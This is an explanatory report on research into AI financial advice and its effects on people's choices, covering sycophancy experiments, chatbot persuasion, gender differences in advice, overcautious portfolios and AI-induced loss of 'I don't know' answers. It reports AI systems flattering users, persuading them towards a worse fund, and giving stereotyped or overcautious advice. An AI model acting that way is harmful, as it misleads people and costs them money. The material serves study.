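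Other models can also be too cautious about investments. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares the portfolios that nine language models and 190 professional advisers recommended for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose more cautious portfolios than the advisers did, but this reduced long-term volatility only slightly. Under the most cautious model's advice, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. But a typical adviser's fee of 1 percent a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, so excess caution is not a fixed trait of AI advice.

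Better prompts can remove some of it. Choukhmane and colleagues wrote an "academic" prompt that listed a person's finances, gave expected returns and tax rules, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser in the client's best interest. The implied β fell to 0.990, spending dropped less after a job loss, and retirees used more of their savings. The advice on rebalancing did not improve.

The academic prompt also stated that the client was single and did not care about wealth after death. Part of the fall in β may therefore come from ruling out bequests as a reason to save, which a good adviser would have asked about. Few users will provide all this information without being asked. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that "regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is."

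### Unequal advice

To compare the advice that different groups get, the researchers repeated the simulation with messages from one group at a time. The simulated people had the same luck with jobs and markets in every run, so any gap in wealth between runs came from the messages and GPT-5.2's answers to them.

| Whose messages | Average wealth at 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
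|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Fewer equities |
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Fewer equities |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Less saving |

Advice that leads to less wealth at 60 is not always worse. Holding fewer equities reduces both risk and average returns, and some people prefer that trade-off. GPT-5.2 also recommends more saving than is optimal in the life cycle model, so people without AI experience may be better off because they are told to save less than others. The gap by financial literacy is harder to defend, since getting a quiz question wrong is not a reason to want less risk.

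The researchers then tested whether the gender gap came from what people wrote or from how GPT-5.2 treated men and women. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83 percent of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended a share of diversified equities in that year that was 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman wrote the message, whichever label it carried. The label "I am a woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whoever wrote the message. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from what users wrote and one-third from the model.

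These figures describe a single year's advice, so they cannot show how much of the $60,000 gap each cause explains. The two causes also call for different responses. Men's messages mentioned stocks more often and women's mentioned safe deposits more often, so some of the difference may reflect what people want. But that cannot explain why GPT-5.2 gives men and women different advice in reply to the same message. It may be inferring people's attitude to risk from their gender, or it may have picked up a stereotype in training. In either case, it would do better to ask people about their attitude to risk.

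Labeling the user as Black, Asian or white had no detectable effect on portfolio advice. Developers may train models to ignore such labels, and the experiment did not test subtler signs of race, such as names or dialect.

People also differ in whether they ask AI about money. In Choukhmane and colleagues' online sample, 48 percent had used it for financial advice or information in the previous three months. The Financial Health Network's *The Early Adopters* found much lower use in its 2025 survey, at 14 percent of people aged 18 to 25 and 1 percent of those 65 and over. The rate was 9 percent among people with high incomes and 5 to 6 percent among everyone else. If the lower figures are more accurate, the households that would gain most from a first $10,000 in savings are less likely to get the advice.

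### What people do with automated advice

The main limit of the simulation is that it assumes everyone follows all of GPT-5.2's advice for a lifetime. Real people may follow it for a month, or follow only the parts they like. The best evidence on what they do comes from robo-advisers, older programs that recommend or manage investments for a client, usually after she answers questions about her attitude to risk.

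Robo-advisers have improved some of the same things that GPT-5.2's advice improves in the simulation. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a robo-adviser at an Indian brokerage. Clients who had held too few different shares bought a wider range and got better returns with less volatility, while those who were already well diversified gained little. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)* (Butt, 2019) adds that clients became less prone to chase trends. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) studied a large American firm that combined a robo-adviser with human advisers, and found that clients moved out of individual shares and actively managed funds into cheap index funds, which lowered their risk.

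Clients of those services had chosen to sign up, and most people do not. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-adviser for French workplace savings plans that left clients free to ignore its advice. It was available to 646,884 employees, but only 14,635 of them, about 2 percent, had subscribed by November 2018.

The subscribers logged in more often, raised their equity share by about 3 percentage points, and earned about 2.6 percent a year more after fees than people who had started signing up and then stopped. Much of the extra return compensated them for taking more market risk. About half came from rebalancing over time, which GPT-5.2 rarely recommends. The robo-adviser emailed clients when their portfolios had drifted too far from their targets, and those who got an email moved their portfolios most of the way back.

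Clients were less likely to follow the advice when markets were falling, as in late 2018 and early 2020. Even so, Bianchi and Brière estimate that automatic rebalancing would have earned them only 0.025 percent a year more on average.

Whether people follow advice also depends on who seems to be giving it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment at a large German savings bank in 2021. They gave 137 customers €100 for each of ten personal loans and asked them to decide, before and after receiving advice, whether to invest in each loan. At least one customer in ten was to receive the proceeds of one randomly chosen decision. The advice came either from an AI model that predicted defaults or from a banker who had seen the model's risk ratings and made the final decision on what to advise.

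On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers' final choices matched that advice 68 percent of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79 percent when a banker was involved. Some of those choices would have matched without any advice. The banker did not make the recommendations more accurate, and a follow-up experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable trusting a person.

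Evidence on newer AI advisers is thinner. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, which found that investors act on an AI-powered adviser's recommendations, and that those who intervene more get worse returns for the risk they take. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* describes a randomised trial that uses credit records to track the debts of consenting students, which would show more than their stated intentions.

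Chatbots can already influence people's choices when money is at stake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. Participants earned more if they chose well (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had less influence. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

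## Whether talking with AI changes beliefs and choices

A chatbot that can talk savers into the worse of two funds could also push them further into their own bad plans. This is the usual worry about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users and support what they already lean towards. People inclined to save nothing, or to hoard, would hear good reasons to do so. If AI advice worked like this, accurate forecasts and models that give weight to the long term would do little to make a society more prudent, because most people would leave the conversation with a stronger version of their initial view.

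### Thirty decisions with a flattering chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this worry on 1,510 American adults. Each participant faced ten tasks drawn at random from a set of thirty. The researchers took the set from an earlier study so they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result.

Several of the tasks concern prudence directly. One is a small test of precautionary saving, in which participants decide how much water to store for the next growing season, when a random shock will raise or lower their supply. In others, they split two dollars between today and next week, or say what payment today would be worth as much to them as $100 in six months. The rest range from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. Most tasks paid real money, usually a few dollars.

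After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards storing a little water or a lot. They then either decided at once or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and came in two versions. One had instructions meant to make it behave like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus one to help the participant "feel confident" in their leaning. Everyone did some tasks with each version and some with no chat.

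The ordinary chatbot drew people away from their leanings even though it was sycophantic. On average, it gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and in all thirty tasks it flattered people more than it criticised them. The table gives choices in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's choices vary without a chat. "Leaning up" means favouring the higher number, such as storing more water.

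| Condition | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change among people leaning up | Change among people leaning down | Final gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | – | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.11 SD | +0.10 SD | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.01 SD | +0.02 SD | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. The added sycophancy therefore did harm by cancelling the effect, but it did not push people further apart.

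Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3 percent expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings apart. Only 10 percent expected them to come together as much as they did. Conlon and Schwardmann raised the subject of sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

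Part of the effect is mechanical. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and when nearly everyone who leans towards an option goes on to choose it, any wavering brings the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used how sure people were instead of which option they chose in those tasks, the effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations in comparable estimates, but it was still the opposite of what most experts predicted. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Tasks about money or risk did not differ significantly from the rest.

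### Whether people who move closer decide better

Talking to a chatbot can bring two people's choices closer together while making both choices worse. Suppose one person would save 4 units and another would save 20, and after talking to a chatbot they save 6 and 18. If the right amount for both is 11, both choices have improved. But if their original amounts were right because the second person has a riskier job, the chatbot has left both worse off.

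On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so people were moving towards the truth as well as towards each other. The gain is small, but it came from a three-minute conversation. On the other tasks, the main evidence of better decisions is that people felt more confident they had chosen what was best for them. This evidence is weak, because successful flattery would produce the same feeling, and people may feel confident where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

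The direction of the changes is still encouraging, because the ordinary chatbot moved the two groups in opposite directions, as good advice would if people's first leanings tend to be too strong.

### Information or reflection

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their leanings when the chatbot gave a greater share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. In tasks with a correct answer, people also moved further when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Longer conversations had no greater effect, nor did those in which the chatbot asked more questions. These results offer little support for the idea that a conversation makes people stop and think, which underlies much of the hope for AI advice.

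If reflection explained the benefit, time and questions should have mattered. The chatbot seems to have helped mostly by giving people information, as a good reference book would. This is a problem for designs such as Forethought's AI coach, in which the user does most of the talking.

The evidence has limits. Every conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so differences in length could have had little effect. The researchers did not randomly vary how many questions the chatbot asked, and it may have asked more of people who were confused. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that facts can also prompt reflection by drawing attention to something a person would have overlooked. The evidence also doesn't cover coaches that work with someone's journals for months. But in Ming's small forecasting study, people who used a "Socratic" model that withheld answers were about as accurate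 as people without AI, which also suggests that questioning alone helps little. Until a trial shows otherwise, designers have better grounds for building tools that inform people than tools that only question them.

### Why flattery did so little damage

People may expect a chatbot to flatter them and allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann set out a mathematical model of this, and a simple example shows how it works. Suppose a chatbot approves of 90 percent of good plans and 60 percent of bad ones, and a user thinks her plan has an even chance of being good. If she knows how the chatbot behaves, its approval should raise her estimate only to 60 percent:

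(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

An objection should lower her estimate to 20 percent, because the chatbot rarely objects to a good plan. It will approve three times out of four, so her estimate will average 50 percent, where it started. The flattery makes the chatbot less informative but doesn't make her overconfident.

Suppose she wrongly believes that the chatbot approves of only 20 percent of bad plans. Its approval then raises her estimate to 82 percent, and an objection lowers it to 11 percent. Because the chatbot still approves three times out of four, her estimate averages 64 percent, and she has become overconfident.

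Two results fit this account. The more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people more than they were used to, moved them less far from their leanings. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their leanings than people who used it less often, perhaps because they had learned to discount its praise. But people chose how often they used AI, so the frequent users may instead have been better at getting useful information from it. If this account is right, newcomers to AI advice are the most vulnerable to flattery, and they may include many of the people who have never had a financial adviser.

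Companies could still make their models more flattering. To check whether they were, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but nearly three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024. Participants also found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again.

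This suggests that market pressure is not making models flatter users more, at least for decisions about a few dollars. But the comparison covered only each model's first reply. Someone who has spent a month telling a chatbot about her divorce may want more comfort from it than someone deciding how much water to store, and a long conversation gives the model more chances to provide it.

### Admired advice and unchanged donations

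People can think highly of AI advice without acting differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with no correct answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, one discussed it with another participant, and one didn't discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice.

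Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. But average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice.

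The study does not rule out an effect of AI advice. The reported figures are consistent with anything from a fall in donations of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who initially leaned towards higher choices lowered them by 0.11 standard deviations, while those who leaned towards lower choices raised them by 0.10, so the average barely moved. Average donations in Maier and colleagues' study would also have stayed much the same if the AI had persuaded generous people to give a little less and ungenerous people to give a little more. Maier and colleagues could not check for this by comparing them with the group that received no advice, because they did not ask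 that group for an initial preference. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

Maier and colleagues also found that a model's preferences in a test can disappear when it gives advice. When they asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to. The researchers counted 87 percent of the AI advisers as affirming the participant's plan, compared with 47 percent of the human ones.

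Laboratory measures of a model's patience and risk aversion may therefore not predict the advice it gives. A model that looks extremely patient in a test may give ordinary advice to an impatient user. In this case, adapting to users protected them from an extreme preference that few of them shared. It would be less welcome if the model's view were prudent and the user's were not.

### Distrust gives little protection

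*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments, with more than 1,250 people, that tested whether people who dislike AI ignore its advice. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, first asked participants whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Participants then looked at an investment, provisionally decided how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. Their decisions earned or lost them real money.

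The change between the two decisions shows how much weight a person gave the advice. For example, someone who planned to invest £40, was advised to invest £60 and settled on £50 moved halfway towards the advice. In all three experiments, people gave AI advice about as much weight as human advice. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they responded to the AI's advice just as much.

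Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* calls the preference for human advisers "algorithm aversion". This preference clearly affects which adviser people choose, but in these experiments it did not affect how they used the advice they received. The result is based on repeated rounds of play. In two experiments that Musso and Kappes (2023) presented earlier, 138 people played 32 rounds and 578 people played 26.

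*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations more often, and were more satisfied with them, when they came from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Yet most people who could choose their adviser chose the professional. The AI's advantage shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation.

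Other evidence favours human advisers. Yang and colleagues found that German bank customers followed identical advice more often when a banker was involved. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong "human superiority effect". The studies used different kinds of advisers, so their results need not agree. A banker whom a customer can meet may reassure her in a way that text labelled "human" does not.

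Musso and Kappes did not test whether the advice was good, so it is hard to say whether their finding is good news. It means that sceptics who would never seek out AI advice could still benefit from it, for instance if their pension provider showed it to them, but also that their scepticism will not protect them from bad advice. Warnings may not help much either. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about issues such as fracking and the death penalty. They largely moved towards the AI's position, even when the researchers had warned them that the AI was biased.

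The same experiment shows why convergence is an imperfect measure of good advice. People who began on opposite sides will also end up closer together if everyone moves towards the position of one biased chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann can use their accuracy results to argue against this explanation for tasks with correct answers, but nobody can check the accuracy of views on the death penalty in the same way.

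### Impatience while the machine works

AI can affect a choice before it has given any advice. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues, published in the Journal of Consumer Psychology. Participants imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human travel specialist or a chatbot for suggestions. Both groups waited 20 seconds and, before the suggestions appeared, had to choose between a rebate of $30 now and one of $35 in four weeks. Those using the chatbot chose the $30 significantly more often and said the four weeks felt further away.

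Taking the $30 means turning down a return of almost 17 percent in four weeks, which would compound to more than 600 percent in a year. Hardly any saver could earn more elsewhere.

Li and colleagues explain the result with the idea of an internal clock. People associate computers with speed, so waiting for one speeds up their internal clock and makes a future delay feel longer. A small distortion is enough to change a choice. Suppose a woman who discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 0.005 per day, can have $30 now or $35 in 28 days. The $35 is worth $30.70 to her now, so she waits. If the four weeks feel like five, it is worth $29.79 and she takes the $30, even though her discount rate for each day she perceives is the same.

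The researchers then removed one part of this explanation at a time. When they told participants that the chatbot took extra time to analyse data and give better recommendations, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when the chatbot answered immediately, and when the later rebate had a calendar date such as October 17 instead of a delay of "one month". Together, these tests make a good case that the effect comes from how people perceive time, not from the advice itself.

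A savings app might easily counter the effect by giving dates instead of delays and by not making people wait just before a choice about the future. The effect may already be weaker with chatbots that visibly take time to reason, because they are no longer so well known for speed, but Petrova reports no test of this.

"Impatience" is a slightly misleading name, because the effect can also make people choose longer commitments. Participants who had waited for an AI preferred a smaller weekly food benefit for fifteen weeks to a larger one for nine. With car loans, they preferred shorter terms and higher monthly payments. A shorter loan usually costs less interest in total, so the same distortion that leads someone to take $30 could get her out of debt sooner.

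Li and colleagues looked for the loan effect outside the laboratory. They found that in late 2022, borrowers on LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loan offers, took shorter car loans than the industry average. They adjusted for credit scores, but people who compare loans online may differ in many other ways, such as how much they dislike debt, so the experiments are much better evidence.

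### Facts, values and what people already believe

The best-known success of AI dialogue is in changing beliefs about facts. In a 2024 trial, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. This contradicted the common view that evidence cannot persuade such believers.

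AI may influence people's values as well as correct their facts. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with correct answers and tasks that depended on people's preferences, or between moral and non-moral tasks. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the biased chatbot misled people even though the question had a correct answer. The existence of a correct answer protects people only if the chatbot presents the facts honestly or the user can check them.

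Whether AI changes people's minds may depend more on how committed they already are to a view than on whether the question is factual or moral. Few people have a settled view about how much water to store on an imaginary farm, but many have one about their political party. In *DeliberationBench*, conversations with AI shifted average opinion on policies without bringing Democrats and Republicans closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes but models designed to be sycophantic or critical sometimes did.

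Sycophancy may also do more harm in personal quarrels. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a past conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to one designed not to be sycophantic. A person who never hears the other side may end a friendship she would have wanted to keep. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment does not show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Someone who broods alone or consults a loyal friend may not hear the other side either.

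Advice can also give people permission to do what already tempts them, even if it contains no new facts. Maier and colleagues cite work by Leib and colleagues in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

### One conversation or months of advice

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved small sums. A few minutes with a chatbot may change a $3 decision without changing a person's habits. Repeated advice could have a larger effect as small changes build up, or a smaller one as people stop paying attention.

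The best evidence from real accounts is favourable. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American users of a wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. People began using the assistant at different times, so she compared changes in their portfolios after they started with changes among other investors over the same period.

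After adopting the assistant, investors put more into index funds relative to individual shares, a shift of 7.6 percentage points. Baldinger also measured how much expected return they gave up by diversifying too little for the risk they took. This loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Any sycophancy by the assistant, such as approving of whatever shares people already liked, did not stop them from diversifying on average.

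These investors chose to use AI, and some may have done so because they had already decided to put their finances in order. Baldinger's estimate of the AI's effect would then include changes they were going to make anyway. Still, the gain among the worst-diversified investors is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it resembles what D'Acunto and colleagues found with an older robo-adviser in India.

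Diversification is also an unusually easy subject to advise on, because the standard advice suits most people and is simple to follow. Personal problems are harder. In a 2025 paper that Maier and colleagues cite, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their well-being did not improve.

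## AI advice and people's sense of what they do not know

Sometimes the best response to a hard question is to suspend judgement, which means declining to answer or decide because one does not know enough. This is often the first step towards finding out more. The homeowner with an uncertain flood risk could gain from a survey of the embankment, but she will pay for one only if she realises that she can't yet tell how safe her house is. If a chatbot gives her a fluent answer, she may stop looking, even when the answer is wrong.

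### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer in a quiz earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If p is a player's chance of being right, her average score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

Answering gains points on average only when the player's chance of being right is above 50 percent. A player who is 30 percent sure loses 0.4 points on average each time she answers.

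The larger the penalty for a mistake, the surer a person needs to be before answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer scores zero. She should then answer only when her probability of being right is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 19 points means she must be more than 95 percent sure. Choosing the dose of a drug from memory is a decision of this kind, because a mistake could do great harm and ringing a pharmacist takes little effort.

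The rule works only if she has a fair idea of p. A player who feels 75 percent sure but is right 15 percent of the time will lose even if she follows the rule.

### Five experiments with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to suspend judgement. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

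In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgement on 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult the model did so on 6 percent. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used stored answers from the first. In the second experiment, the rates were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it.

The other three experiments also used stored answers, and about half the participants could win or lose money. A right answer earned them 10 cents, a wrong one cost them 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries appear in search results. People answered "I don't know" about as rarely as when they had to ask for the AI's answer.

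Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that with AI advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 percent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. These figures come from different experiments. The "I don't know" figures are from the second experiment alone, while the accuracy figures combine the participants in the last three experiments who had no money at stake. Only the third experiment measured confidence. In that experiment, people who had neither AI advice nor money at stake answered "I don't know" to just 17 percent of questions, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. AI had the same kind of effect throughout, but no single group showed all three changes at the sizes reported.

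The accuracy figures are also shares of all six questions, including those people left unanswered. When people without money at stake did answer, they were right 33 to 41 percent of the time without AI and 7 to 11 percent of the time with it. The AI therefore lowered the quality of their answers even more than the headline figures suggest.

The confidence ratings are the most worrying result. Without AI and with no money at stake, people in the third experiment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 27.6 percent of the questions right. On average, they had a fair idea of how little they knew, although this doesn't show that they could tell which of their answers were right. With AI, they rated their confidence at 75.9 on average but got 10 percent right. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a similar problem in logical reasoning.

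### What the wrong answers cost

The last three experiments used the quiz rule for payment, with 10 cents in place of a point. The table covers the participants who had money at stake. The last two columns are calculated from the shares that Marcoccia and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Access to AI | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
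| Third | No | 21% | 33% | 46% | −7 cents |
| Third | Yes | 2% | 17% | 81% | −38 cents |
| Fourth | No | 41% | 27% | 32% | −3 cents |
| Fourth | Yes | 8% | 16% | 76% | −36 cents |
| Fifth | No | 39% | 27% | 34% | −4 cents |
| Fifth | Yes | 7% | 14% | 79% | −39 cents |

Someone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have broken even and beaten the average in every group. Even people without AI answered too often, since fewer than half of their answers were right, but people with AI lost five to eleven times as much.

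In the fourth experiment, about 60 percent of the extra loss came from participants with AI answering questions that people without AI left open. The rest came from getting questions wrong that people without AI got right. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some participants gave up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a confident wrong suggestion.

Many participants probably copied the AI. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, appear to match the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have been right about 11 percent of the time, close to the 9 percent that people with AI averaged when no money was at stake.

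Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, it reduced how often they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions. It also raised the share of questions they got right from 11 to 16 percent and the share they left open from 2 to 8 percent. The researchers had predicted that money would make people suspend judgement more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed a significant weakening.

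The confidence ratings may explain why money did not help more. In the third experiment, people who had AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Someone who is 73.5 percent sure expects to gain about 5 cents by answering, so under the rule she should answer. But these people lost about 6 cents per question. A penalty does little to restrain people who believe they are probably right, although a larger one might have led more of them to check.

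### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong so that they could separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of its quality. People would have had good reason to say "I don't know" less often if the advice had usually been right, but it was usually wrong, so better information cannot explain why they did.

This is a good reply, but it does not show that the participants were foolish to trust the AI. Nobody had told them that the questions were traps, and many had probably seen chatbots answer questions about films correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the other questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. Under the quiz rule, copying an AI that is right more than half the time earns points on average, and copying one that is right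 90 percent of the time earns an average of 0.8 points per question.

The experiments therefore can't show whether AI makes people more or less accurate in everyday use. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, for example, a short chat with an ordinary model improved accuracy. The experiments also can't show whether people suspend judgement as rarely when the AI is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested this. If they do, failing to suspend judgement will be harmless on most questions but dangerous on a few. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 19, someone who copies an AI that is right 90 percent of the time loses an average of 1 point per question.

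A more realistic study had better results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether legal cases met a list of requirements, with help from an assistant that was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. They caught most of its wrong recommendations and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. A legal reviewer can presumably check a recommendation against the case file, while most of the film participants probably had little more than their memories to rely on.

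People can also rely too little on advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes research in which people underused good advice and fell furthest short of the best possible results when their advisers were best. Making everyone more sceptical would worsen this problem, so a useful remedy has to help people tell good advice from bad.

### When the AI disagrees

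AI advice can also make people less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Participants talked briefly in pairs, and each decided how much money to give the other. They then predicted how much their partner had given, rated their confidence, and saw an estimate they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set this estimate above or below each participant's own. Participants could then change their predictions, and they rated their confidence again.

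Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected it, so a person could keep her answer and still become less sure of it. The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the fall may have come from asking people to reconsider. The experiment also doesn't show that people's predictions got worse.

Some people who had good reason to doubt themselves took the advice into account. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 percent of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14 percent of the more confident. This difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

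These results may be compatible with those of the film experiments. Many of the film participants had no answer until the AI gave them one, while Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already made a prediction when the AI contradicted it. AI may raise people's confidence when they have no view and lower it when they do, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. In both cases, poor or made-up advice changed how sure people felt.

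### Showing how confident the AI is

A natural remedy is to display the AI's confidence beside its answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The suggestions were right half the time.

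The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels were high on right answers and low on wrong ones, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Every suggestion carried a label, so the experiment does not show whether accurate labels are better than no labels.

Users may not reward a developer for accurate confidence labels. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants rated advice labelled as high confidence at 2.48 and advice labelled as low confidence at 1.87. They rated advice with accurate labels only slightly higher than advice with misleading ones, at 2.21 against 2.09.

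Real models also produce less reliable labels than the ones that worked best in this experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

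More detail about uncertainty did not make people more careful, and none of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, and those who saw a score for each step also checked less themselves.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took the score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. A person who reads "85 percent" that way will probably check less than someone who expects a mistake in about one answer in seven.

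In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each about gardening, mathematics or medicine. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence label at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The study did not measure whether people would have acted on the answers.

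### Hedges and silence

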